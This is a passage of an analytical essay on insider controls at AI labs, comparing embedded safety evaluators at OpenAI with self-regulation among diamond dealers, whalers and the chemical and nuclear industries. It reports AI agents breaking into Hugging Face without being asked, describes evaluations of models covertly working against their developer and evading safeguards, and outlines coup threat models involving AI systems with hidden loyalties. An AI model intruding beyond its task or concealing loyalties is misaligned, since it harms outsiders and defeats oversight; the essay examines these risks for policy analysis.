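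In October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

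Outsiders can't easily settle who is right. A lab has to enforce rules on confidential information, because insider controls largely consist of such rules, but it can also use them against people who tell an evaluator something true and unwelcome. Whatever OpenAI's real reason was, colleagues could see that it had dismissed the man who dealt with the investigators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. If many of them felt that way, evaluators would hear less from them.

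OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four assessors.

- Apollo Research has six people inside for four months, looking at whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this.
- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. The two have also agreed, so far only in outline, on a test of the company's monitoring.
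- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is spending six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, as it explained in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help to monitor and debug training.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was pleased with the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. He also noted that Goodfire's work looks like a contract to help OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI described those researchers as the work's main audience.

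Critics focused on access to staff. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio, quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. That is a fair answer for a pilot about how models behave, but it would be a poor one for insider controls, because an engineer who had seen a senior manager misuse a model could not discuss it with the assessors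 without the company knowing.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI almost explicitly addresses the difference between observable and verifiable information. Apollo's team may learn things from conversations with OpenAI staff, but may publish them only if OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unflattering, and Apollo may describe how the removals affect what readers can judge. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right to explain its limits an essential part of the agreement.

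The clause works rather like the cotton associations' circulars about traders who refused to arbitrate. Apollo may be unable to publish what an employee told it, but everybody can see that the company would not confirm something. A lab that refuses once can plausibly cite security, but if it refuses five times in four months, readers will start to draw conclusions, as the mills did about merchants who kept shipping late. This depends on Apollo using the clause freely, and an assessor who hopes for a second contract has some reason not to.

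Because METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, it is also the labs' closest equivalent to the cotton shippers' confidential inquiries. It could hardly tell one client what it had learned inside the other, but it can publish on both using similar methods, so readers can compare the results. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* reports that METR had already run a second risk assessment exercise between August and October. It also explains how to analyse whether a developer's internal AI agents could cause serious harm without being caught.

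Nobody seems to have commissioned the same analysis for a chief executive. None of OpenAI's four assessments covers what staff or leaders do with the models, although both kinds of assessment would use some of the same records. Checking Apollo's claim that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI during internal use requires looking at how staff used them. An evaluator doing this might well notice a strange request from an executive. It is less clear whether the evaluator could report it, since their agreement covers the behaviour of models.

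Evaluators could cover insider controls with fairly small changes to these terms. They would need a copy of the access logs that nobody at the company, including its chief executive, could edit, and permission to hear from any employee without telling the company. They would also need the right to say publicly if the company withdrew either one. An executive could still do his work on a system he had kept out of the logs, but he would need engineers to build and run it, and any of them could talk to the evaluators.

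## Bounded stakes, from diamond dealers to decisive technology

If an engineer helped an executive run a model outside the logs, both would risk their careers. Whether that restrains them depends on how much their careers are worth compared with what the model could get for them. Diamond dealers face the same kind of comparison every day. A broker on 47th Street in Manhattan may carry stones worth many times his yearly income, and hardly anyone could trace the stones if he vanished with them.

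### How dealers trade on a handshake

*Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) described the New York Diamond Dealers Club nine years before Bernstein's study of cotton. The club had 2,000 members and, in most years, a waiting list. An applicant needed two years in the trade, and the club posted his picture for ten days so that members could object. About 80 per cent of the rough diamonds entering the United States passed through a member's hands.

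Dealers could hardly do without credit. De Beers, the cartel that then controlled at least 80 per cent of the world's rough diamonds, sold them in boxes ten times a year and demanded payment within a week. A manufacturer needed three or four months to cut a box and sell the stones, and 30 to 40 per cent of polished sales fell in November and December. So dealers often sold one another stones for a promise to pay in thirty or sixty days.

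They sealed these deals with a handshake and the words *mazel u'broche*, "luck and blessing", which made the agreement binding under the club's rules. A lawsuit in New York could take three years, and judges were reluctant to compensate a dealer for business he missed while his money was tied up. Dealers also valued secrecy, and suing exposed a dealer's affairs, so it damaged his reputation even if he was in the right.

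Every member therefore agreed to take disputes with other members to the club's own elected arbitrators. Members filed about 150 complaints a year. Bernstein estimates that 85 per cent settled during compulsory conciliation, but she also writes that thirty to forty a year went to judgment, which would put the share that settled between 73 and 80 per cent. The arbitrators gave no reasons and could award whatever damages they thought right. When one dealer accused another of stealing a stone and then remembered where he had put it, they ordered the accuser to apologise in public and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

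If the loser paid promptly, the club kept the case secret. If he did not pay within ten working days, the club posted his picture and the decision in its rooms and notified the other diamond exchanges, or bourses, around the world. Each of the roughly twenty bourses had promised to enforce the others' awards as far as its country's law allowed. New York courts would confirm an award too, but winners rarely had to ask. The heaviest penalty fell on dealers who defied an award, so a dealer who had cheated could often still save his business by paying.

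The arbitrators also suspended members more often than they expelled them. A suspended dealer behaves well because he hopes to come back, while an expelled one may feel that he has nothing left to lose and sue the club, as the price-list publisher Martin Rapaport did. The bylaws let expelled members reapply after two years, but the club did not routinely readmit them.

### Reputation as a bond

Bernstein calls what a dealer puts at risk his *reputation bond*. As with the Maghribi agents, it is the future income that cheating would cost him, less whatever he could make up elsewhere. Nobody holds any money as security, but the dealer forfeits the bond if other dealers stop trading with him.

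Suppose a dealer earns $200,000 a year more in diamonds than he could in other work, and expects to carry on for fifteen years. At 5 per cent interest, that extra income is worth about $2.1 million today. Other dealers will almost certainly hear if he doesn't pay for a parcel, because the seller knows when the money is due. He therefore does better to pay for a parcel worth $1 million but, if money is all he cares about, to disappear with one worth $3 million.

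Bernstein accepted that a dealer might cheat when one contract was worth more than his good name, but thought it unlikely in practice because dealers usually sold the largest stones at public auction. Auctions produced a reliable price and kept the most tempting stones out of private deals. She gives no figures on how often big defaults happened.

The trade also relied on a sealed envelope to keep brokers from misreporting offers. A buyer who made an offer through a broker would have the stone sealed in an envelope with his terms written on the outside, and would sign across the seal. Without this, a broker who had received an offer of $500 a carat could tell the seller it was $400 and keep the difference. The others would seldom catch him, so even a valuable reputation would not deter him much.

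The system did not prevent every theft. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported a fraud stretching from Spain to Los Angeles in which somebody took $14 million worth of stones over six months. The local dealers it called were unmoved, and several had not heard of the case. One said that once in a while there is a bad apple. Their calm suggests that the stakes were also bounded because other dealers could go on working even if a theft ruined the victim. The trade could therefore survive an occasional failure to deter theft.

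### Family and religion as further bonds

Fear of losing future business seems too weak to explain why thefts are so rare. Richman (2006), in *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage*, notes that brokers' commissions can be as low as 1 or 2 per cent. A broker who sells a $1 million parcel honestly earns $10,000 to $20,000, so he needs 50 to 100 such sales to earn the value of one stolen parcel. Even if a fence paid him only half that value, he would need 25 to 50 sales to match it. The club cannot do much about a thief who never wants to trade again, and neither can a court if he has left the country.

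Richman divides the trade into two groups with different reasons to be honest. Dealers and jewellery manufacturers mostly belong to family firms. A young dealer starts with his family's reputation, and an elder promises to cover any losses he causes. He later passes the family name on, perhaps to several children at once. This removes most of the final-round problem, since a dealer about to retire still cares about what his relatives will earn.

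In the earlier example, the dealer's own bond falls from $2.1 million to about $370,000 when he has only two years left to work. But suppose that two of his children are in the trade, that the family name is worth $100,000 a year to each of them, and that each will work for thirty years. If he cares about their income as much as his own, his bond is about $3.4 million, more than it was when he had fifteen years left.

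The other group are brokers and cutters, most of them ultra-Orthodox Jews and few of them well off. Richman calls them "diamond-studded paupers". Many hope to stop working and study religious texts, and they don't usually want their sons to follow them into diamonds. Membership of their community keeps them honest, because it gives them things they cannot get anywhere else, such as honours in the synagogue, places in particular schools and good marriages for their children. Most men marry and have children before they start work, so they are well settled by the time anyone trusts them with stones. Rabbis and neighbours can also impose small punishments, such as withholding an honour or a role in daily prayers, before anyone considers excommunication, which is very rare.

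Economists call such things *club goods*, because only members can enjoy them. In Richman's model, a person who has none of them gets no satisfaction from anything else, however rich he is. The model surely overstates this, since people do leave these communities, but it explains a great deal. In his review of Richman's book *Stateless Commerce* for the Independent Institute, Lee Benham retells a conversation Richman had on 47th Street with a fairly poor man who was holding millions of dollars' worth of untraceable diamonds. When Richman asked why he didn't just take them and go, the man replied, "Where would I go?"

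Another religious community, the small group of Jains from the town of Palanpur in western India, entered the modern diamond trade with similar family firms and similar habits of marrying and doing business among themselves. By the time Richman wrote *Ethnic Networks, Extra-legal Certainty and Globalisation*, nine out of ten diamonds sold each year were polished in India, and Indian families had become a large part of the Antwerp market.

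Their success also put the old arrangements under strain. Richman thought that reputation works only among people who know one another, and that fewer of them do as a network grows. Merchants also had to trade with people from other communities, whom their own rabbis or elders could not discipline. Each community had a reason to keep its members honest with outsiders, because a good name brought everyone more business, but doing so became harder as the groups grew. Meanwhile, De Beers set up a venture in 2001 with the luxury group LVMH to sell diamonds under its own brand, which customers could trust instead of a chain of middlemen.

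Nine years later, Richman (2017) reported in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that trust among merchants had eroded and that they had lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. A column on IDEX Online, a diamond news site, compared the problem to the Madoff fraud because dealers whom everyone had trusted were suddenly acting out of character. Some offered their creditors overvalued stones instead of the money they owed. National Jeweler's *Retired judge now to settle disputes at diamond exchange* reported that Israel's exchange gave its larger disputes to a former judge instead of a panel of long-standing members. A spokeswoman said the exchange was meeting "the new realities".

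Globalisation is probably only part of the explanation. The IDEX column was about dealers under financial stress, and a bond that consists of future profit shrinks in hard times, as it did with insolvency in the cotton trade.

### What people at the labs stand to lose

The labs have grown from hundreds of people to thousands far faster than the diamond trade did, and few of their staff have anything like a family firm to protect, but their incomes are very large. If an OpenAI engineer earned the reported average of $1.5 million a year in stock, had a 95 per cent chance each year of staying in the industry, and lost all the stock income if the industry shut him out, his bond would be worth about $14 million at 5 per cent interest. This is a rough estimate. Including his salary and his standing among friends would raise it, and including what he could earn in another field would lower it.

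A $14 million bond deters a lot of ordinary misconduct. Even if colleagues caught only one offence in twenty, the expected loss would be $700,000, and very few people would gain that much by skipping a security review or reading a colleague's files.

The company also has a bond, which is the future profits it could lose. Reuters reported that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and a valuation is a guess about those profits. Rival labs could take away only a small part of them, because most of the money comes from customers. Customers may not punish a company for long, either. Facebook lost nearly a fifth of its stock-market value in less than two weeks in March 2018, after newspapers reported that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users, but its shares had recovered by the middle of May.

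It is harder to say what a chief executive stands to lose. Mark Zuckerberg has a fortune in Meta shares, but he also controls a majority of its votes, so the board can't remove him against his will. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and the company's 2025 restructuring gave him none, so he mostly stood to lose his position and reputation. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, so their personal loss from a fall in the company's value would be smaller than their holdings suggest, though the wealth may still matter to them. All of these people probably also care a good deal about their place in history, which has no measurable monetary value.

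### What they could gain

Some possible gains can be roughly priced. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. An engineer at a lab who could direct a strong hacking model with its safeguards off might attempt a theft of that size, which would bring him about a hundred times his bond if it succeeded. He might also sell a copy of the weights. The buyer would save the cost of a training run, which can be hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and even a payment of $100 million would be about seven times the engineer's bond.

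Money tempts an engineer more than it tempts a founder who already has billions. The founder would gain little from another billion and has much more to lose if he is caught stealing it. He might be more tempted by a lasting lead over every competitor, or by political power, because he can't buy either so easily.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the strongest claim about such a gain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research nonprofit Forethought. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed help from many people, such as soldiers, officials and workers, some of whom might refuse. AI systems that could do these people's jobs would remove the need to persuade them.

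"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three routes to a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that other organisations then use. Military robots, for example, could pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI abilities in hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design to themselves, and use them to gain power until a coup became possible.

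If any of these is feasible, the gain has no obvious upper limit. Measuring the value of controlling a country in years of an executive's salary makes little sense.

### The argument from decisive gains

The argument against relying on reputation is as follows.

1. Some people at a lab may come to control a model that could give them decisive commercial, cyber or political power.
2. Their colleagues and rivals can take from them no more than their careers, friendships and good name are worth to them.
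3. For at least one of these people, the expected gain from misusing the model is greater than that.
4. Success would also protect that person from punishment.

If all four are true, reputation will not deter the person who most needs deterring. The last premise makes this conclusion much harder to avoid, but it isn't strictly necessary, because a large enough gain would outweigh any punishment.

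Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give reasons to doubt that a model could confer decisive power. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* appeared in the same month as the Forethought paper and does not reply to it. They argue that organisations absorb new technology slowly, and that what a model can do in the lab gives its owner power only after years of adoption, testing and regulation. On this view, a lab's leader might have a model that is brilliant at strategy and still have no army, courts or tax collectors. Defenders can also use AI, for instance to find and fix flaws in their software before hackers find them.

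Slow adoption is a good objection to the routes that need robots or AI officials, because governments would have to buy and install these first. It is a weaker objection to hacking, which needs nobody's cooperation. Defenders also benefit from a model only once they have it, and while Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a few insiders had it but most defenders did not. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked. Both cases fall far short of a coup, and Hugging Face noticed the attack, but they suggest that a cyber gain well above an engineer's bond is already plausible. The political gain remains a forecast.

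The premise that a group can take only so much is true almost by definition, but a thief may also feel guilty, and a failed plotter may go to prison. Guilt and the fear of prison already restrain people who have far more direct means of taking power than an AI executive does. Most generals never attempt a coup, although they have tanks and soldiers, and many must have thought they would govern better than the government. Fear of failure probably explains a good part of this.

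Failure matters because a plot is a gamble, whereas a broker who decides to steal already has the stones in his pocket. Write V for what success would be worth to the plotter, B for everything he would lose if he failed, and q for the chance of success as he sees it. If success puts him beyond punishment, he loses B only when he fails. He therefore holds back when

q × V ≤ (1 − q) × B,

or, put another way, when V is no more than B × (1 − q)/q. If he thinks that he has one chance in a hundred, his bond outweighs a prize up to 99 times as large. At one chance in ten it outweighs a prize nine times as large, and at even odds only a prize equal to the bond itself.

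So a modest bond can deter a plotter even when the possible gain is enormous, as long as he expects to fail. But if he places no limit on what power is worth to him, any chance of success, however small, will outweigh the bond. The deterrent also depends on his own estimate of his chances, and people who run AI companies have often succeeded at things that others thought impossible.

The premise about expected gain holds if even one person is tempted, and many people at the labs have some kind of access. Suppose that 200 people could each do serious harm, and that each has a one in a thousand chance of finding the gain worth it. The chance that at least one is tempted is then about 18 per cent. The diamond trade, with thousands of members, can tolerate this kind of risk because the other members can absorb a $14 million theft. A society could not absorb a successful coup in that way, so deterring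 199 of the 200 may not be enough.

The diamond trade offers the least guidance on the last premise. A poor broker who fled 47th Street with a parcel would lose his community and could not stop the bourses from hanging up his picture. A leader who had won decisively might control the newspapers that would report on him, or no longer need the staff who would refuse to work for him. In 2023 OpenAI's employees could reverse a decision of their board in less than a week because the company was worth little without them. The more of the work AI does, the weaker this kind of threat becomes. The leader might even keep his place among the people he had betrayed, if enough of them found it safer or more profitable to stay on good terms with him.

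For now this premise looks weak, because the labs still depend on their staff, their suppliers and their governments. Plenty of people could punish a leader who tried to seize power today and failed, and they could probably do so for some time even if he seemed to succeed. The premise will become stronger if AI systems replace the staff and get into the security services, and people outside the labs may be slow to notice how far this has gone.

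The club's preference for suspension also bears on a plot that has already begun. If labs and governments promised to ruin anyone who had taken a first step, such as ordering an engineer to stop the logging, a plotter who thought he was about to be exposed would have a reason to continue, because stopping wouldn't save his bond. Offering a lighter penalty to those who stop, confess and hand over what they took would preserve some of the bond. The engineers who helped him probably matter most here, since each of them can end the plot and might do so if he could confess without losing his whole career. Such an offer would also make first steps somewhat less risky. It would be foolish to extend it to somebody who had already sold the weights.

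### Small breaches and split access

One reply is that most insider breaches are nothing like a coup. Staff share passwords, skip reviews and take files when they leave. A bond worth millions of dollars is more than enough to deter most of these breaches if colleagues care about them and sometimes catch them. Deterring small breaches also helps prevent large ones, because anyone planning something serious would probably have to commit some small ones along the way, such as getting an account he shouldn't have or an exemption from logging.

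This is a good reason to enforce minor rules, but it gives little reason to expect the major problem to be solved without further measures. Nearly all the expected harm at a lab may come from the few cases where the gain from a breach is largest compared with the bond. Colleagues are also likely to forgive a senior person's small breaches, since that person will generally have a plausible reason for them.

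Another reply is that labs can limit the gain instead of enlarging the bond, as diamond dealers did when they sent the biggest stones to auction. The two-person rule already does this by forcing a thief to find an accomplice, and a lab could require more than two people.

The table shows how much difference this makes, assuming that the plot succeeds if no helper reports it, that the plotters share the prize equally and have equal bonds, and that success puts them all beyond punishment. Each figure is the largest total prize their bonds would still outweigh, as a multiple of one person's bond.

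| Helpers needed | Each helper has a 30% chance of reporting | Each helper has a 5% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 30 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 380 | 7.4 |

If an engineer needs ten helpers, and three in ten of his colleagues would report him, the risk of losing their bonds outweighs a prize 380 times as large as each person's bond. With the $14 million bond, that prize would be over $5 billion, more than three times the Bybit theft. Splitting access can therefore do a great deal to deter engineers, even when the gain is much larger than any one person's bond.

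A chief executive belongs in the right-hand column, because he can pick helpers who are loyal to him or who don't understand what they are helping with. With ten such helpers, the limit falls to about seven times one bond. Political power is also hard to divide equally, and he may keep most of it. The table leaves out the worst case, in which an AI system can do what the helpers would have done. He then needs no helpers, nobody is left to report him, and the bond deters nothing. This is a simplified version of the Forethought argument. It suggests that labs should be especially careful about letting AI agents act as the second approver for anything that could be misused, because an agent that obeys the executive is not an independent check.

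Labs can also reduce what a successful thief or plotter gains. Benham suggests that cheap technology for identifying individual diamonds could change the trade, presumably because stolen stones would be much harder to sell. Something similar may be possible with model weights. A lab can encrypt them so that they run only on particular chips in its own data centres, which makes a stolen copy worth much less. Encryption doesn't stop an executive from misusing the model inside the lab. Wider access is a better limit on him, and Davidson et al. recommend giving several parties access to the most powerful systems so that no small group has sole control. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar view from the opposite starting point, since they think that restricting AI to a few companies concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

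Sharing carries a risr that auctions did not. Several bidders can look at a large diamond without any of them being able to steal it, but every organisation with access to a strong hacking model is another place where somebody could misuse it. Sharing turns a decisive gain for one group into a smaller gain for many, some of whom will be less careful than the lab. It is probably still worthwhile for government evaluators and for companies that defend important networks. It is much less attractive for abilities that favour attackers whoever holds them, such as help with biological weapons.

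Limits on computing power don't require wider access. Even a very capable model can do only as much as its chips allow, and a plot that depended on thousands of copies working for weeks would use a noticeable share of a data centre. A lab could require a separate team to approve any internal project above a set amount of computing power, and a cloud supplier such as Google or Amazon could keep its own record of the use. An executive could overrule the team but would find it harder to alter the supplier's record.

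## Harm to outsiders and whose interests a group's norms protect

A supplier's record of unusual computing use protects people only if someone who sees it is willing to act. Most of the people a misused model could hurt, such as the owners of a hacked network, have no dealings with the lab or the supplier. Order without law has mostly protected members of the group that maintained it. A diamond dealer who cheated usually cheated another dealer, and a merchant who shipped bad cotton hurt a mill in the same trade.

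In *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, Ellickson (1989) proposes that a close-knit group's norms tend to maximise welfare, measured by just two costs to its members. These are transaction costs, the trouble of settling who gets what, and deadweight losses, the gains that members miss when they fail to cooperate. This measure leaves out costs to outsiders, so a norm that saves members 10 and costs outsiders 100 fits the hypothesis as well as one that saves members 10 and harms nobody.

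### The whalers and the whales

Ellickson's evidence came from whaling ships of about 1750 to 1870. In the mid-nineteenth century one whale could fetch more than $2,000, about three years' income for an average American family, so two crews claiming the same whale had a lot to fight over. Many of the captains came from a handful of New England ports, where gossip about their conduct at sea would reach their neighbours. They also met at sea, in visits they called gams, to swap letters, supplies and news of whales.

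Whalers' rules varied with the whales they hunted. Off Greenland, British crews hunted right whales, which are slow and fairly docile. A whale belonged to a crew for as long as a line tied it to their boat, and if it broke loose, anyone could take it. Sperm whales dive deep and fight, and a crew often had to cut the line to save the boat. American crews who hunted them tended to give the whale to whoever harpooned it first, as long as he kept up the chase. Around the Galápagos Islands, where sperm whales swam in large schools, a ship that had harpooned a whale and attached a float to it split the carcass equally with the ship that took it. The first ship to find a school could then attach floats to as many whales as possible and leave the killing to later arrivals.

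Each rule rewarded the hardest part of the work and was fairly easy to apply. Ellickson found no fishery that awarded a whale simply to whoever had hold of it, a rule that would have encouraged ships to hang back and steal.

Deal (2011) disputes part of this account in *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms*, arguing that scholars relied on a court's mistaken description of whaling in the North Pacific, and that crews in the Sea of Okhotsk settled their disputes case by case. Ellickson had also doubted that the custom was as uniform as the parties in that case had agreed it was. But Deal also credits the crews' closeness and their economic interest in settling, so the disagreement is mainly about whether they had firm rules, and very little about whether they could manage without courts.

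Neither version protected the whales. Ellickson offers two reasons why the whalers had no norm limiting the catch. First, setting a sensible quota required a scientific understanding of how whales breed and a way to count catches worldwide, which gossip between captains could not provide. Second, the New Englanders feared that ships from the southern United States or Japan would enter the trade, so it may have been in their interest to take as many whales as they could first.

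If whalers overhunted because a quota was too complicated, AI labs might do better by setting up a competent organisation to run their controls. But if whalers overhunted because it was profitable, better organisation would only have made them more efficient at it. Some norms would likewise benefit labs at outsiders' expense. For example, an understanding that nobody publicises a rival's security failures would spare every lab some embarrassment, but it would keep customers from learning that they needed to protect themselves.

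Outside courts don't necessarily correct such norms. In the reported British and American cases over whale carcasses, judges deferred to the whalers' customs once a party had proved them. They were deciding what was fair between two crews, and nobody in court represented the people who would later want whales.

### The price list that the diamond club tried to stop

The New York Diamond Dealers Club used its sanctions to protect its members' income from Martin Rapaport, a dealer who published prices. In the late 1970s the Gemological Institute of America began issuing certificates that graded polished stones on a standard scale. Rapaport published a weekly list of prices for each size and grade. Dealers with little skill at judging stones could now compete with experts, and retailers could see roughly what their supplier had paid for a stone. Prices fell, and manufacturers' profits shrank.

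Rapaport had broken the trade's norm of secrecy. Bernstein explains that secrecy helped to keep new competitors out and government regulation away, so it benefited insiders at the expense of almost everyone else. (The list was not an unmixed gift to consumers, since its prices ran 15 to 30 per cent above those in real sales. A retailer could quote the list price and make an ordinary price look like a bargain.)

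In the early 1980s the club's directors expelled Rapaport. The official reason was that he had insulted the trade's dealers in the press by saying, "If the devil himself showed up they would sell to him," but in Bernstein's account the real reason was his price list. The club also sued him for price-fixing and asked a rabbinical court to bar him from the Jewish community until he stopped publishing. The publicity led the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether the club itself was restraining trade, though it later dropped the inquiry. Rapaport challenged his expulsion in court, settled on undisclosed terms, and got his membership back. By 1992 he sat on the club's board of arbitrators, and dealers around the world used his list.

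According to Bernstein, the club can punish a member only by damaging a reputation that the market already values. When the club announced that a dealer had not paid a debt, other dealers had a selfish reason to refuse him credit. But Rapaport had paid his debts and kept his contracts. Other dealers learned from his expulsion only that the directors disliked him, and they could keep trading with him at no extra risk.

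This should reassure an engineer who exposes misconduct at a lab. His employer can call him disloyal, but a rival will refuse to hire him only if it thinks that someone who reports a crime is also likely to leak ordinary secrets. Some employers may well think so, but they would have a better reason to avoid an engineer who had sold model weights, because he might sell theirs too.

Bernstein's point also implies that outsiders can expect little protection from this kind of market. Suppose that an executive uses his lab's model to break into a foreign newspaper's email. A bank choosing a model to process its loan applications would learn nothing from this about the model's accuracy, but it might worry that the people who run the lab would read its files too. Customers will therefore punish harm to strangers to the extent that they expect similar harm themselves.

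### Two industries whose accidents fall on the public

Industries sometimes try to protect outsiders, usually because outsiders have become a threat to them. Nash found that American trade associations regulated their members' environmental practices only in industries that the public and the government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

The chemical industry is an example. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Polls also showed that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association required all of its 180 or so members, which made most of the industry's output, to adopt a programme called Responsible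 Care.

Its codes contained more than a hundred management practices. They told a company to keep reducing its waste but not by how much, so it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could in theory expel a persistent offender, but a member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It had never expelled an offender when King and Lenox studied the programme.

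King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the programme with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using data on about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 firms. They weighted each plant's reported emissions by toxicity and compared it with plants of similar size in the same line of business. Firms were more likely to belong if they were larger, better known, or more polluting than comparable firms. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap lost statistical significance once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about saying that the programme had made members worse, though they were more confident that it had not made them better. The industry cut its weighted emissions by almost half over the period, but members improved no faster after 1990 than before.

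A working paper criticised this method because firms that choose to join may differ from others in ways that also affect pollution, and because the data on plants' output were poor. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger corrected for the choice to join by using the characteristics of a firm's other plants, which affect whether the firm joins but should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. They still found no reduction in pollution across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution relative to output by 7 to 9 per cent.

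King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care acted as a smoke screen, making careless firms look like careful ones. People who might have put pressure on the careless firms could not tell which they were. Companies were protecting their shared reputation, which King and Lenox call a "reputational" commons, and either cleaner air or better public relations would have improved it.

The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, with no obvious benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no discernible effect on the frequency or severity of plant accidents. Either study could have missed a small benefit. Still,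 a certifier can truthfully report that a company has all the required procedures even if its emissions have not changed.

The nuclear industry went further after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams that include engineers from other utilities to inspect and grade each plant. The grades are confidential, but INPO has discussed them in front of the utilities' chief executives as a group, and the utilities' mutual insurer has tied premiums to them. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which ordered a shutdown in one case.

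| | Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1989, after Bhopal | 1979, after Three Mile Island |
| What members had to do | Adopt management practices and set their own targets | Meet operating standards |
| Who checked | The company itself, and outside certifiers from 2005 | Inspectors from INPO and other utilities |
| What a poor performer faced | Offers of help | A bad grade in front of its peers, higher premiums, possibly the regulator |
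| Evidence of effect | No measurable fall in pollution | Large improvements, but no non-members to compare |

Among the groups whose members kept each other honest, INPO is the clearest example of one that helped bring down a member's leaders over a danger to the public. In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The following January INPO sent the utility's directors a scathing report that blamed its senior management. Within weeks the company's president had resigned and its chairman had announced his early retirement.

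In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees credits the nuclear industry's self-regulation with transforming safety. The title refers to the incentive behind it, since a meltdown at one company's plant could turn the public against all of them. By the industry's count, unplanned reactor shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s.

But other things changed at the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protest movements whose members learned enough engineering to find faults in particular plants, and to the stricter enforcement that followed the accident. Nearly every operator joined INPO at once, so nobody can compare members with non-members, as researchers did for the chemical industry. INPO and the NRC also both missed the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that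 acid had eaten through the full thickness of the carbon steel in one part of the reactor's lid, leaving only the thin stainless-steel lining.

The difference between the two programmes is probably due partly to INPO's penalties and partly to the regulator's presence behind them. King and Lenox add that there were few nuclear utilities, and that they competed little because the state regulated their business. INPO remains close to the regulator and helped prepare the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

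Like the utilities, AI labs are few, but they compete far more fiercely. So far their collective promises resemble Responsible Care. Each lab writes its own safety framework, and the White House accord is voluntary. The results from the chemical industry suggest that a lab with poor insider controls would have the most to gain from signing such a promise. If those results are a guide, outside auditors will help only if they test whether the controls work, for instance by trying to copy model weights without approval, and if failing the test has consequences for the lab.

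### Whose side the staff took at OpenAI

Insider controls on an engineer protect the employer as well as the public, but those on a chief executive mainly protect outsiders, and staff would have to enforce some of them against their own leader. The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 is the best-known test of whose side a lab's staff would take.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, it ran a nonprofit that controlled the company, and its stated duty was to humanity, not to investors. The directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and in dismissing him they at least claimed to be acting for people outside the company. After nearly all the staff threatened to leave, the directors agreed to reinstate him.

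On an unflattering reading, the staff were protecting their leader and their money. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and his dismissal put the deal in doubt. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so they risked little by threatening to leave. Business Insider later reported that some employees had felt pressure to sign the letter. The move would also have taken their work to an ordinary company, whose board had no duty to humanity.

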